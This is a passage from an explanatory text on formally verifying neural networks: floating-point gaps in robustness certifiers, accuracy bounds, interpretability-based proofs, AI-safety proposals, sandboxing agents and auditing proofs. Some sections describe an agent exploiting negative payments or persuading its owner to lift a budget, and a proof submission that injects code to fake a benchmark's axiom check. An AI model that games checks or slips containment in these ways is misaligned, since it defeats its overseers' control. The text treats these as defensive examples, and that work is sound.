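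In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched systematically for such failures. They darkened an image until the verifier MIPVerify could only just prove it robust, then looked nearby for an image that the running network labelled differently. They constructed such pairs for several PyTorch implementations of the same network. MIPVerify also calculates in floating point, so some of the error was in the verifier. An exact checker, like the one in Imandra, removes only the verifier's error.

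Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that interval arithmetic has a related weakness. Its bounds always contain the exact result, but they may not contain the floating-point result of adding the same numbers in a different order. In the example above, subtracting first gives an interval from 1 to 1, while a deployed network that adds first returns 0. The `check` function from the discussion of interval arithmetic has this problem too, even if it uses exact fractions.

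Szász and colleagues also built networks whose behaviour depends on the precision or order of the arithmetic. All ten verifier configurations they tested wrongly approved some of these networks. The networks were designed to deceive, so the result matters most to someone who receives a network from an untrusted source. Interval arithmetic is reliable if the order of operations is fixed and known, and if it follows that order and the deployed network's precision and rounding rules.

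### A certifier verified in Dafny

Checking robustness with a Lipschitz bound takes much less computation. For the two-neuron network, the bounds of 3 and 2 showed that A's lead shrinks by at most 5ε. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) wrote a program that applies this kind of check to larger networks, and proved it correct in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. For each pair of classes, the program computes a bound L on how fast the gap between their scores can change. It certifies an output if the winning class's lead over every other class is more than L·ε for that pair, with ε measured as straight-line distance.

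To find L, the program needs the operator norm of each weight matrix M, which is the largest factor by which M can stretch a vector. Programs often estimate the norm by power iteration, repeatedly multiplying a starting vector by MᵀM (Mᵀ is the transpose of M) and measuring how much M stretches the result. M cannot stretch any vector by more than the norm, so the estimate is never too high and is usually too low. L is then too small, and the program may certify inputs that are not robust.

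Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration instead, which approaches the norm from above. Each step replaces M with MᵀM, which squares the norm. The program then takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never below the norm, and undoes the squaring with further square roots. For a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, the norm is 2 and the estimates are:

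| Steps | Power iteration from (1, 1) | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

If power iteration starts from (0, 1), its estimate stays at 1 forever.

Tobler and colleagues also found bugs in an earlier, unverified certifier by Leino and colleagues. The certifier certified any output in which all the classes tied, whatever the value of ε. It also underestimated L for networks with very small weights. On one such network, it reported that 98.42% of the MNIST test images were both correctly classified and robust at ε = 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found counterexamples for 8,682 of the 10,000 images.

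The verified program took 17 minutes to compute its bounds for an MNIST network and certified 95.74% of the test images at ε = 0.3. The bounds for CIFAR-10 took 19 hours. After that, each output takes about 8 milliseconds. The proof assumes a few standard facts about norms as axioms.

The program calculates with exact fractions, so its own arithmetic has no rounding errors. But its theorem assumes that the program receives the network's exact output, and a deployed network's output is rounded. Tobler and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave it to future work.

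### False certificates from a verified program

A Lipschitz bound is usually too cautious, so it might have left enough slack to absorb the rounding. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, shows that it doesn't. Murray tested the verified program on its original networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. For each network and number format, a search found 30 inputs that the program certified even though the running network labelled a neighbour within ε differently. The distances depended on the format:

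| Format | ε for the false certificates |
|---|---|
| 16-bit | about 0.0004 to 0.009 |
| 32-bit | about 0.00000004 to 0.000002 |
| 64-bit | about 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

For these networks, ε is usually between 0.141 and 0.3. At those distances, Murray found no false certificates for the test images in 32-bit arithmetic.

That changed when Murray deliberately added between one and four million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelled it in the output layer, much like adding and subtracting 100,000,000 above. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the program still certified 9,549 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. At least 204 certificates were false for Fashion MNIST and at least 370 for CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of the CIFAR-10 certificates.

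The Dafny theorem doesn't strictly cover the altered networks, because its definition of a network has no biases, but the certificates would still be correct in exact arithmetic. Rounding is therefore unlikely to matter for an ordinary 32-bit network at the usual distances, but a user who didn't train the network can't assume this.

### Subtracting the rounding error from the lead

Increasing L doesn't solve the problem. In the layer that adds and subtracts 100,000,000, an input of 4 gives 0, and the next 32-bit number above 4 gives 8. L would have to be about 17 million to allow for this jump, and the check would then certify almost nothing.

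Murray keeps L as it is and subtracts the rounding error separately. The new check is

lead − L·ε − E_centre − E_ball > 0.

The lead is the value that the running network computes at the given input x. E_centre bounds the rounding error in that value. L·ε bounds how much the exact lead can shrink between x and a neighbour, and E_ball bounds the rounding error in the lead at the neighbour. If the result is positive, the running network gives every neighbour the same class as x.

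For the two-neuron network at (1, 1), the lead is 1 and L·ε is 5ε, with distance measured by the largest change in a coordinate, as before. E_centre is 0 because the calculation at (1, 1) uses only small whole numbers. E_ball is less than 0.00000012, so rounding reduces the guaranteed distance of 0.2 by less than 0.00000003. With the extra layer, each score could be wrong by up to 4, which is more than the lead, so the check rejects the input.

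In a deep network, each layer magnifies the error it receives and adds rounding error of its own. For a sum of n products in 32-bit arithmetic, the new error is at most about n/2²⁴ times the sum of the products' absolute values. Murray also has to prove that no number becomes too large for the format. The pen-and-paper proof of the bound holds for any order of addition, but the Rocq proof covers only one.

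Murray proved the theory in Rocq, building on LAProof, a library of error bounds for linear algebra. Generative AI helped write the proofs, and Murray audited the definitions, axioms and main theorems. The development adds ten axioms, all standard facts about the operator norm. A separate program, about 2,000 lines of unverified Python, performs the check.

The table shows the share of test images certified in 32-bit arithmetic. EMNIST is a set of handwritten characters. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic and used measurements from that run to tighten the error bounds.

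| Data set | ε | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| EMNIST (62 classes) | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The CIFAR-10 network loses more than half of its certificates because the error bound grows with the norm of the input vector, which is typically 207 times ε for CIFAR-10 and only 35 times ε for EMNIST. Murray shows that network size doesn't explain the loss, since the EMNIST network has the same hidden layers.

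The new program is also much faster. It computes the CIFAR-10 bounds in 19.5 seconds because it does most of its calculations in 64-bit arithmetic, with an allowance added for its own rounding.

However, it certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. This is a serious limitation because developers often use short formats to save time and memory. Many chips multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32-bit arithmetic, and Murray suggests that modelling this could help.

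The certificates also depend on the software that runs the network. TensorFlow replaces extremely small 32-bit results with zero, which the Rocq theory doesn't allow for, so Murray ran the networks with a simple NumPy program instead. An extension of the theory to TensorFlow's behaviour exists only on paper.

### Leaving room for error in a safety proof

A proof about a whole system can allow for rounding in a similar way. The car in the crosswind stays on the road if its controller's error is below 1.25. If rounding never changes the controller's output by more than 0.01, proving a limit of 1.24 over the real numbers is enough. The user needs a bound on rounding that holds for every allowed input. Comparing outputs on a few inputs can't provide that, even if they agree to within 0.001, as Brucker and Stell's did with TensorFlow's.

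Some safety arguments fail if there is any error, however small. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) describes a robot that can only stop or move towards a wall. At distance p from the wall, it may choose any speed v for which T·v ≤ p, where T is the time until its next decision. Over the real numbers, it never hits the wall. But at p = 0 the only safe speed is exactly 0, and any positive error causes a collision. Stopping earlier only delays the collision, because further errors can keep moving the robot forward. If the robot can also reverse, it can stay safe by choosing v so that T·(v + δ) ≤ p, where δ is the largest possible error.

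Teuber and colleagues treat this as a game. The controller chooses an action, and an opponent then chooses the worst error within the stated limits. Errors can come from the sensors, the calculation, or the motors and brakes that carry out the action. The set of permitted actions is robust if the controller can always choose one that keeps the system safe.

They applied the method to a cruise-control network with 256 ReLUs, for which their earlier work had proved safety over unlimited time. The permitted actions were not robust, because the proof relied on the car braking at exactly its maximum rate. They changed the rules and proved the new version safe in KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for systems that mix software and continuous motion. A neural-network verifier then showed that the network was safe even with an error of up to 1.0 in the acceleration. This check took 9.3 minutes, compared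 with 2 minutes without the error.

The tool Daisy then generated code for the network that keeps the rounding error within this limit, which took about an hour and a half. The code uses fixed-point numbers, which are whole numbers with an implied binary point. A looser limit can also make the hardware faster. For a simple robot controller with a limit of 0.25, Daisy used at most 17 bits per number instead of 32, and the running time fell from 68 processor cycles to 30. The final guarantee depends on KeYmaera X, the verifier, Daisy and the compiler, and no single kernel checks all of their work.

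### Modelling the operations or verifying the code

A property with no margin needs a more exact model. One example is the line-classifier lemma in which the noise reaches exactly the highest permitted value. In Rocq, a user can define the network with rounded operations from Flocq, a library for floating-point arithmetic. The theorem is then about the rounded sums, computed in a stated order. Isabelle and HOL Light have similar libraries.

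Rounded addition does not obey the ordinary laws of arithmetic that tactics such as `lra` rely on. A common solution is to give each operation its own error variable, but the dosing network would need about 18,000 of them. If the deployed software changes the order of its sums, the user also has to revise the model.

Another option is to verify the program that runs the network. Manino and colleagues tested eight automatic software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code in C, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the correct answer for 11% of the tasks and a wrong one for 3%, so about one in five of their definite answers was wrong. They also couldn't reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

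Verified C code still has to be compiled. Some settings let the compiler reorder sums, or merge a multiplication and an addition into one operation that rounds only once. The verified compiler CompCert preserves the program's floating-point results, but it doesn't produce code for graphics processors.

Developers may also change the weights after the proof. Quantisation replaces them with coarser numbers to make the network smaller and faster. If the permitted values were 1/16 apart, the compass network's weight of −2.39879656 would become −2.375, a change of about 0.024, which is far larger than the import error of 0.00000004 described earlier. To verify the quantised network, the user would need to import its weights and prove the theorem about those. Vehicle's hash of the network file would reveal a change to the weights, but not a new compiler or graphics processor.

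Quantisation can make the proof easier, though, and Jia and Rinard suggest it as a remedy. If the network calculates only with integers and none of them overflows, its sums are the same in any order.

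## Accuracy bounds, transformers and the behaviour of language models

The theorems so far hold for every input in some region. Many users of a classifier would rather know how often it will be right on the inputs they give it. Nobody can list those inputs in advance, so a theorem about accuracy usually treats them as random draws.

### Bounding a classifier's true error

*Certifying the True Error* (Bagnall and Stewart, 2019) describes MLCert, a Rocq development for theorems of this kind. A network's true accuracy is the chance that it correctly labels a new example from the distribution it is used on. That distribution is unknown, so the user measures accuracy on m examples and asks how far the result could exceed the true accuracy.

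For a network fixed before anyone looks at the data, Hoeffding's inequality gives an answer. The chance that measured accuracy exceeds true accuracy by more than ε is at most e^(−2ε²m). Training breaks this condition, because it picks a network that does well on the training examples. MLCert therefore allows for every network that training could have produced. If there are |H| of them, adding up their separate chances gives

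P(measured accuracy > true accuracy + ε) ≤ |H| · e^(−2ε²m).

The number |H| is finite because a computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits. With B bits in total, |H| is 2^B. Setting the right-hand side equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √((B·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

Bagnall and Stewart used TensorFlow to train two networks on 240,000 handwritten digits. Each network had 784 inputs, ten hidden ReLUs and ten outputs. One had 2-bit weights, and its parameters take up B = 15,944 bits. If the allowed probability of failure, δ, is one in a billion, B·ln 2 is about 11,052 and ln(1/δ) is about 21. The margin of error, ε, is then √(11,073/480,000), or about 0.152, so a training accuracy of 92.5% guarantees a true accuracy of at least about 77%.

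| Weights | B | Training accuracy | Guaranteed from training data | Test accuracy | Guaranteed from test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-bit | 15,944 | 92.5% | 77% | 92.6% | 91% |
| 16-bit | 127,104 | 95.8% | 53% | 95.7% | 94% |

The 16-bit network is more accurate, but its guarantee from training data is much worse because it has eight times as many bits. The guarantee from test data uses 40,000 images that were not used in training. The network was fixed before it was tested on them, so |H| drops out of the formula and ε is 0.016 for a network of any size. Even if a team had trained 1,000 networks and used the test set to pick the best, ε would rise only to 0.019.

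The training-data bound is useless for large models because it guarantees nothing once a network has more than about 2.9 bits of weights per training example. A network with a billion 16-bit weights would need about 2.2 trillion labelled examples to bring ε down to 0.05.

The Rocq theorem treats TensorFlow as an unknown function from training sets to weights, so it holds however the training works. For the same reason, it doesn't contain the figure of 92.5%, which unverified scripts measured by running a program generated from the Rocq definitions. The one-in-a-billion chance is over the draw of the training set. Very few training sets would give such a misleading result, but the theorem can't rule out that the actual one is among them.

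These accuracy bounds assume that the examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as the inputs the network will meet in use. Bagnall and Stewart warn that this assumption fails if somebody poisons the training data or if the inputs change after deployment. They suggest using such bounds in a proof that a car's brake controller will very probably stop the car. That looks difficult, because a controller's output affects its next input, so its inputs are not independent. A bound on average accuracy may also be too weak for a controller. One that makes ten decisions a second and gets 99.9% of them right makes a mistake about every 100 seconds on average.

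The code repository, OUPL's *MLCert* (2018), requires Coq 8.8 and was last updated in March 2021, so a user today would probably have to port it. More recent work is in Lean. Bagnall and Stewart had left open a bound based on Rademacher complexity, which describes how well a class of networks can fit random labels and is a more refined measure than the number of bits. Sonoda, Kasaura and colleagues proved this bound in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025).

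An accuracy bound can be formally proved and still be loose. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes accuracy bounds for deep networks as typically vacuous, impossible to compute or limited to particular kinds of model. It proposes instead to bound the error rate of a simpler model and how often that model disagrees with the deep network. If the simpler model is wrong on at most 5% of inputs and the two disagree on at most 2%, the deep network is wrong on at most 7%.

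### Shorter proofs from knowing how a network works

A proof of accuracy doesn't need statistics when the set of inputs is finite and known. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. A transformer is the type of network behind today's language models. It computes attention weights, which set how much each item in a sequence affects the output.

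There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences, and each transformer was trained on less than 2.5% of them. The simplest proof runs the network on every possible sequence. This gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, but the computation grows exponentially with sequence length.

Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs by first working out how the networks find the maximum, a kind of research called mechanistic interpretability. They found that the network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by 1, then copies the number that gets the most attention. In the sequence (5, 60, 58, 12), 60 gets about twelve times as much attention as 58, so the network outputs 60.

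One of their proofs checks only sequences with at most three different numbers. Attention produces a weighted average, so if the network is right on (5, 60, 5, 12) and (58, 60, 58, 12), for example, it is also right on (5, 60, 58, 12). If the network fails on one of the checked sequences, the proof counts every sequence that depends on that one as wrong. The guaranteed accuracy is therefore lower than the true accuracy.

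Even shorter proofs analyse parts of the network separately and assume the worst about how they combine. This loses information, as interval arithmetic does for x − x. Suppose one part contributes y and another z − y, with y between 0 and 10 and z between 0 and 1. The sum is z, which is never negative, but the separate minimums are 0 and −10, which give a lower bound of −10. Gross and colleagues reduce the loss by moving the second part's average over z, which is ½ − y, into the first part. The parts become ½ and z − ½, and their minimums add up to the correct minimum, 0.

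| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| At most three different numbers | 95.31% | 2²⁵ |
| Parts analysed separately, with averages moved | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| Parts analysed separately, without this step | 34.9% | 2²¹ |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. For sequences of twenty numbers, running the model on every case would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, while the second proof guarantees 88.4% accuracy in under two minutes. One of the crudest approximations guarantees correct answers for only about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences of four numbers.

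Gross and colleagues do not report checking these proofs in Rocq or any other proof assistant, although Gross is one of Rocq's developers (AXRP, *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, 2025). Each proof consists of a general theorem, proved on paper, and a program that calculates the bound for a particular network. The program uses floating-point numbers, and Gross and colleagues leave the effect of rounding to future work. They mention that Isabelle/HOL's logic would be suitable. The theorem and program divide the work in the same way as `check` and its theorem in the discussion of interval arithmetic, so a Rocq or Isabelle version looks feasible, though it would need verified bounds on the exponentials in attention.

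Accuracy bounds are much harder to prove for larger networks. Any explanation of a network leaves small unexplained errors, and a proof has to allow for these combining in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy guarantee useless.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), co-authored by Gross, tries to avoid writing a new proof by hand for every network. A crosscoder is a second network that describes the activity in many layers of the original network as a combination of features from one shared list. In principle, one procedure can turn any crosscoder into a proof about the network it describes. The error bound at each layer is the previous bound times that layer's Lipschitz constant, plus the new error from that layer. If the constant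 were 2 and each layer added 0.01, the bound would exceed 10 after ten layers. For a small language model that writes children's stories, the bounds were informative within a single layer of one type but vacuous for the whole model.

Other recent work proves narrower claims. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses solvers to check whether part of a transformer makes the same decisions as a short symbolic program on every input in a stated domain. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify facts about attention, such as which items receive the most, for every input in a small neighbourhood. Such results could confirm or refute a researcher's explanation of a mechanism, but they don't show that a language model behaves well.

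### What a theorem about honesty would need

A theorem that a language model f is honest might have this form:

for every prompt x in X, Honest(x, f(x)).

Somebody has to define both X and Honest. The set of all prompts of up to 1,000 tokens is easy to define, but with 100,000 possible tokens it has about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ members, most of them gibberish. The set of prompts that people will send has no such definition. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that neural networks usually lack such a definition of their real inputs.

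The predicate is harder to define. Honesty usually means not asserting what one believes to be false, so a formal definition would have to specify which patterns of numbers inside a model count as beliefs. A definition of truthfulness avoids this problem but requires a formal record of the facts. Harmlessness depends on what happens after somebody reads the text. Text that states the lethal dose of a common medicine is useful to a nurse but dangerous in the hands of a poisoner, and a definition based only on the text would treat both cases the same.

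A developer could train a second network to score text for harm and define "harmless" as a score below 0.5. This gives an exact formula, but a proof would then be about the scores, and anyone relying on the proof would have to trust the second network. As with the dosing specification, a useless system could also meet this definition. For example, a model that answers every prompt with "I can't help with that" would probably pass.

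Other properties of language models can be stated exactly but not feasibly proved. One example is that, for every prompt of up to 1,000 tokens, a model reveals a particular password with probability below one in a billion. The probability can't be zero because models normally choose each token at random, and standard ones give every token a positive probability. The property may be true, but for a large model there are too many cases to check and the bounds are too loose to prove it.

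| Property of a large language model | Is there an exact formula? | Is a proof feasible? |
|---|---|---|
| It scores at least 90% on a fixed list of 10,000 questions | Yes | Yes, by running it on all of them |
| It almost never reveals a given password, whatever the prompt | Yes | Not with known methods |
| A compressed version always gives the same first token | Yes | Not with known methods |
| It is honest | None agreed | There is nothing definite to prove |
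| It causes no harm | None agreed | There is nothing definite to prove |

Better provers may eventually make a proof about the password possible. They can't do the same for honesty until people agree on a formula.

### Guaranteed safety and its critics

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro nevertheless argue that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of very capable AI, because no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. Finding the proofs may take a powerful AI, but a small trusted program can check them. They also expect AI to extract the algorithms that networks have learned and rewrite them as ordinary code, which is easier to verify.

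David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a more general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It combines a safety specification, a verifier and a world model, which describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The verifier produces checkable evidence that the AI meets the specification in that world model. For the car in the crosswind, the world model is the equations for wind and motion, and the specification is that the car stays on the road.

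Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, and that nobody can model the physical world accurately enough for the threats that matter most. One reply is that an inexact model can be enough if it allows for a range of conditions, as the car's does for wind, or bounds the probability of harm. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), adds that software can check during operation whether observations still fit the model, and a backup controller can take over if they don't. This is a good answer for a car or a power grid, but a poor one for an AI that might manipulate people or design a disease, because nobody knows what ranges to put in the model, and the damage may be done before any monitor detects it.

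The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, considers provable guarantees for large neural networks unworkable as a long-term goal. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes an alternative, heuristic explanations, which would give reasoned estimates of how a network behaves instead of worst-case guarantees.

Supporters of proof can reply that nobody has to verify the large network if it writes a program or a small controller together with a proof, because a checker can reject any output whose proof fails. The network then needs no more trust than a hammer does. This works for code and controllers, but not for a conversation or a piece of advice, where there is no theorem to prove.

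A third difficulty is that someone has to write the specification. Ammann accepts this, and expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce. Proposed remedies include tools that show people edge cases and hidden assumptions, and fair ways for those affected to decide what risks are acceptable. These are research aims. Kappelmann and colleagues' model missed significant faults in its own paper, which suggests that people will have to do much of the auditing themselves for now.

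### Where the Safeguarded AI programme stands

The largest test of these ideas described here is the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government research funding agency. It started in 2024 under Dalrymple, and Ammann now directs it. The plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers".

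The programme has since changed course twice. ARIA first cancelled a strand that would have developed specialised AI for writing proofs and models, and moved its £18 million to software tools. Dalrymple's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025) explains that general models were improving so fast that they would probably gain most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later cancelled a planned round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

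As of late 2026, the programme is building an open-source toolkit that lets many AI agents produce verified software and models. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page also lists eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million, including work on containing AI agents and protecting the code on Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Neural controllers are still within its scope, but proving that a general language model is safe is not among its current goals.

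### Proving the software around the model

Containing an agent is a more modest goal than proving it honest, and existing methods suit it well. In the compositional method used for the car, the user has to find a network property ψ that implies safety. If the surrounding software is strict enough, safety follows for every possible f, so the user doesn't need to find ψ. The theorem then covers models of any size, including those that nobody has trained yet.

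Suppose a language model can request payments from an account, and a small program tracks the remaining budget r, which starts at £100. When the model requests an amount a, the program pays it and subtracts a from r if a ≤ r, and otherwise refuses. If the model requests £60, £50 and £40, the program pays the first and third. After every step, the total paid plus r is £100 and r is never negative, so the total paid never exceeds £100. The proof is a short induction that a hammer or a language model could easily complete.

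However, the theorem doesn't prevent overspending if the bank ignores negative payments. A request for −£1,000 passes the test and raises r to £1,100. The model can then request £1,100. The requests still total £100, as the theorem requires, but the account has lost £1,100. The mistake is assuming that the bank processes negative payments. The programmer can fix this by refusing negative amounts.

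Such a program is useful only if the model has no other way to reach the account, which the operating system has to ensure. Proofcraft (2026) announced in August that it had completed the security proofs for the seL4 kernel on AArch64, a common 64-bit processor architecture from Arm. The proofs cover the implementation code, and the newest part, on confidentiality, shows that the kernel prevents an application from learning information without authorisation. A password in a separate compartment would be safe from a model running on seL4, provided the password wasn't in the model's training data or prompts. This is much easier to prove than the password property in the table above, because the proof doesn't involve the model's weights.

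The guarantee holds under a published list of assumptions, and the proof that an AArch64 system starts up in the intended configuration had only begun. There is some evidence that such proofs help in practice. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme in which systems built with seL4 and other verified components, including a crewed helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers.

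Isolation can't make the permitted channels safe. A model that is allowed to message its user can still send false messages, and it may be able to persuade the account's owner to raise the budget.

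## Checking a finished proof before relying on it

A proof normally reaches a reviewer as a folder of source files, along with a claim such as "the controller keeps the car on the road". The reviewer has to find out whether a kernel accepts the files and whether the theorem in them supports the claim. This takes five steps:

1. Rebuild the proof from source.
2. Read the final theorem with every definition unfolded.
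3. List what the theorem assumes.
4. Match the weights and constants to the deployed files.
5. Test the theorem by trying to break it.

### Rebuilding the proof

Tjark Weber warned in a mailing-list discussion that Isabelle's source files, called theories, "are not actually machine-checked proofs". They are text that Isabelle may or may not accept. He added that proof assistants were developed among users who typically act in good faith, which a reviewer can't take for granted.

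The reviewer should run the proof assistant on a clean copy of the files, without any compiled files from the author. For Isabelle, the command is `isabelle build`. It should reject `sorry`, which accepts a statement without proof, unless the option `quick_and_dirty` is on. The project's settings file can turn this option on, so the reviewer has to read that file too.

The Isabelle version also matters. Isabelle2025-1, released in December 2025, accepted `sorry` during builds because of a confusion of options. *Isabelle2025-2 supersedes Isabelle2025-1* (Makarius, 2026) announced a replacement the following month. Anyone relying on a successful build in Isabelle2025-1 should build again in a later version.

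A successful build also checks only the theorems. The `value` command just prints a result, and the build succeeds whether that result is True or False. Brucker and Stell's graph version of the compass network has four `value` commands that seem to compare the network with TensorFlow on the four test images. But all four use the first image, so three of them compare the network's output for that image with the prediction for a different one. The lemma that follows pairs the images and predictions correctly, so it is the part to rely on.

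### Reading the statement

It is safer to read the theorem in the source files than in the paper, because papers contain misprints. Desmartin and colleagues print a lemma that every solution lies in one of the two branches of a ReLU split. As printed, both branches require the ReLU's input to be at most 0, so a solution where the input is 1 lies in neither branch and the lemma is false. The Imandra code in the same paper has the correct bound.

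The reviewer then looks up the definition of each name in the theorem, then of each name in those definitions, until only standard library concepts are left. For a theorem about a particular network, the search should lead to the actual weights. If it leads to an undefined function, as in Vehicle's files, the theorem contains no information about the trained network beyond what somebody has assumed.

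Notation can hide a difference even from a careful reader. Suppose a Rocq file contains this line:

> Notation "x < y" := (x <= y).

At ε = 0.2, the two-neuron network's score for B never exceeds its score for A, but the two are equal at (0.8, 1.2). With this notation, Rocq would display the true theorem "B ≤ A" as "B < A", which is false. The command `Set Printing All` makes Rocq print the formula without any special notation. In Isabelle's editor, the reviewer can click on a symbol to jump to its definition.

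HOL Light has a related problem with types. The formula "for all x and y, x = y" is true if x and y belong to a type with only one element. HOL Light normally prints the formula without the type. If a user copies the printed formula back in, HOL Light gives x and y a general type, which makes the formula false.

HOL Light doesn't always read its own output back correctly, which caused problems for Rao and colleagues' cryptographic benchmark. They had HOL Light reprint the benchmark's 2,284 statements with as many type labels as possible, to disguise them so that a language model couldn't simply recall a proof from its training data. This worked for only about 70% of the statements. They kept the original text for the remaining roughly 700 and reported the problem to HOL Light's maintainers. Full type labels help a human reader, but the reviewer should therefore not treat printed text as the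 theorem itself.

### Listing the assumptions

| System | Check | Good result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocq | `Print Assumptions` | "Closed under the global context", or only familiar library axioms | Conditions written into the theorem, and use of `vm_compute` or `native_compute` |
| Isabelle | `thm_oracles` | No oracles | Added axioms and unmet locale assumptions |
| Isabelle | Text search for "sorry" | No matches | Imported files outside the search, and other ways to skip a proof |
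| HOL Light | `axioms()` | The three standard axioms | Conditions written into the theorem, and which theorem uses which axiom |

A theorem about real numbers in Rocq will usually depend on a few library axioms that are no cause for concern, such as the principle that two functions are equal if they agree on every input. For the car in the crosswind, `Print Assumptions` should also list `controller` and the axiom `safe`, which is the assumption that the network satisfies ψ. The reviewer has to ask who established that the network satisfies ψ, and how.

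If the author instead makes ψ a hypothesis, as in the dosing theorem, ψ no longer appears in the list of axioms, but the theorem still depends on it. A reviewer therefore can't rely on a short list of axioms without also reading the hypotheses.

`Print Assumptions` has also had a bug. Rocq sorts types into levels called universes, because a type that contained all types would lead to a contradiction. A user can switch off the check on these levels, and `Print Assumptions` is supposed to report that. VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking* describes how passing a definition through a module parameter marked "Inline" can lose this record, so that a proof of a contradiction appears as "closed under the global context". The bug affects versions up to 9.2.0, but Rocq's separate checker, coqchk, rejects the compiled file.

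In Isabelle, `thm_oracles` reports `sorry` as an oracle named `skip_proof`, so it provides a second defence against the build problem described above. It also reveals uses of `eval`. It doesn't list axioms, which users add with `axiomatization`, so the reviewer should search for that word as well.

Locale assumptions need more care. `thm_oracles` finds nothing wrong with the car's safety theorem in Vehicle's locale, although nobody has proved the assumption about the controller in Isabelle. The reviewer should print the theorem from outside the locale. The assumption may appear there only as the locale's name, so the reviewer should unfold that name, then look for an `interpretation` command that applies the locale to the actual network. Brucker and Stell's compass files contain such commands for their own locales.

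HOL Light's `axioms()` lists all the axioms asserted in the session, not just those a particular theorem uses. The three standard ones concern extensionality, choice and the existence of an infinite set. An extra axiom may be harmless if the theorem doesn't use it, but HOL Light normally discards proofs, so the reviewer can't easily check whether it does. Removing the extra axiom and rebuilding is simpler.

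### Automatic checks in a benchmark

Rao and colleagues had to automate this part of an audit because their benchmark accepts proofs from any language model. Their script calls `axioms()` before and after running each submission and reports "CHEATING" if the lists differ. This catches `new_axiom`, which adds an axiom openly, and `CHEAT_TAC`, HOL Light's equivalent of `sorry`.

The script compares two lists instead of looking for the three standard axioms because the benchmark itself uses CHEAT_TAC. The benchmark replaces the proof of every earlier lemma with this placeholder to save time and hide the original proofs. An "OK" therefore means the goal follows from the earlier lemmas, whose real proofs are in Amazon's library.

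A submission could also attack the script. The benchmark pastes each answer into a larger program, roughly in this form:

> prove(goal, ANSWER)

An answer with an extra closing bracket could end this call early and then run further commands, such as one that replaces `axioms` with a function that always returns the old list. Rao and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a common attack on databases. To prevent it, they first run an OCaml parser on each answer and reject it unless it is exactly one valid expression.

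These checks work well here because the organisers write the statements and definitions. When the same author supplies both the theorem and the proof, the checks don't help a reviewer decide whether the theorem is the right one.

### Matching the weights and constants

The reviewer needs the deployed network file, its hash, and the definition in the logic. An exact comparison may fail for a harmless reason, such as the Isabelle importer's rounding to eight digits. For the compass weight described earlier, rounding the Isabelle fraction to the nearest 32-bit number recovers the TensorFlow weight. A short script can do this for all 46 numbers and compare them with the file bit by bit. Eight digits are not always enough to recover a 32-bit number, so a mismatch in the last bit should be investigated rather than rejected immediately.

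A matching file is evidence only about the weights. The reviewer also has to compare the input order, any input scaling and the activation functions, and check whether the proof accounts for rounding.

Other constants need the same treatment. The drug rates in Daggitt and colleagues' printed command differ from those in the exported Rocq file, and the printed command is probably a misprint. The file gives 0.4149 and 0.415 as bounds on e^(−k_e·t*). Its value of k_e = 3.5 gives about 0.41495, which lies between them, while the command's value of 4.5 gives about 0.3227. Vehicle also takes the exported values from the cache of the verification run, so a reviewer could settle the matter by opening the cache.

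### Testing the theorem

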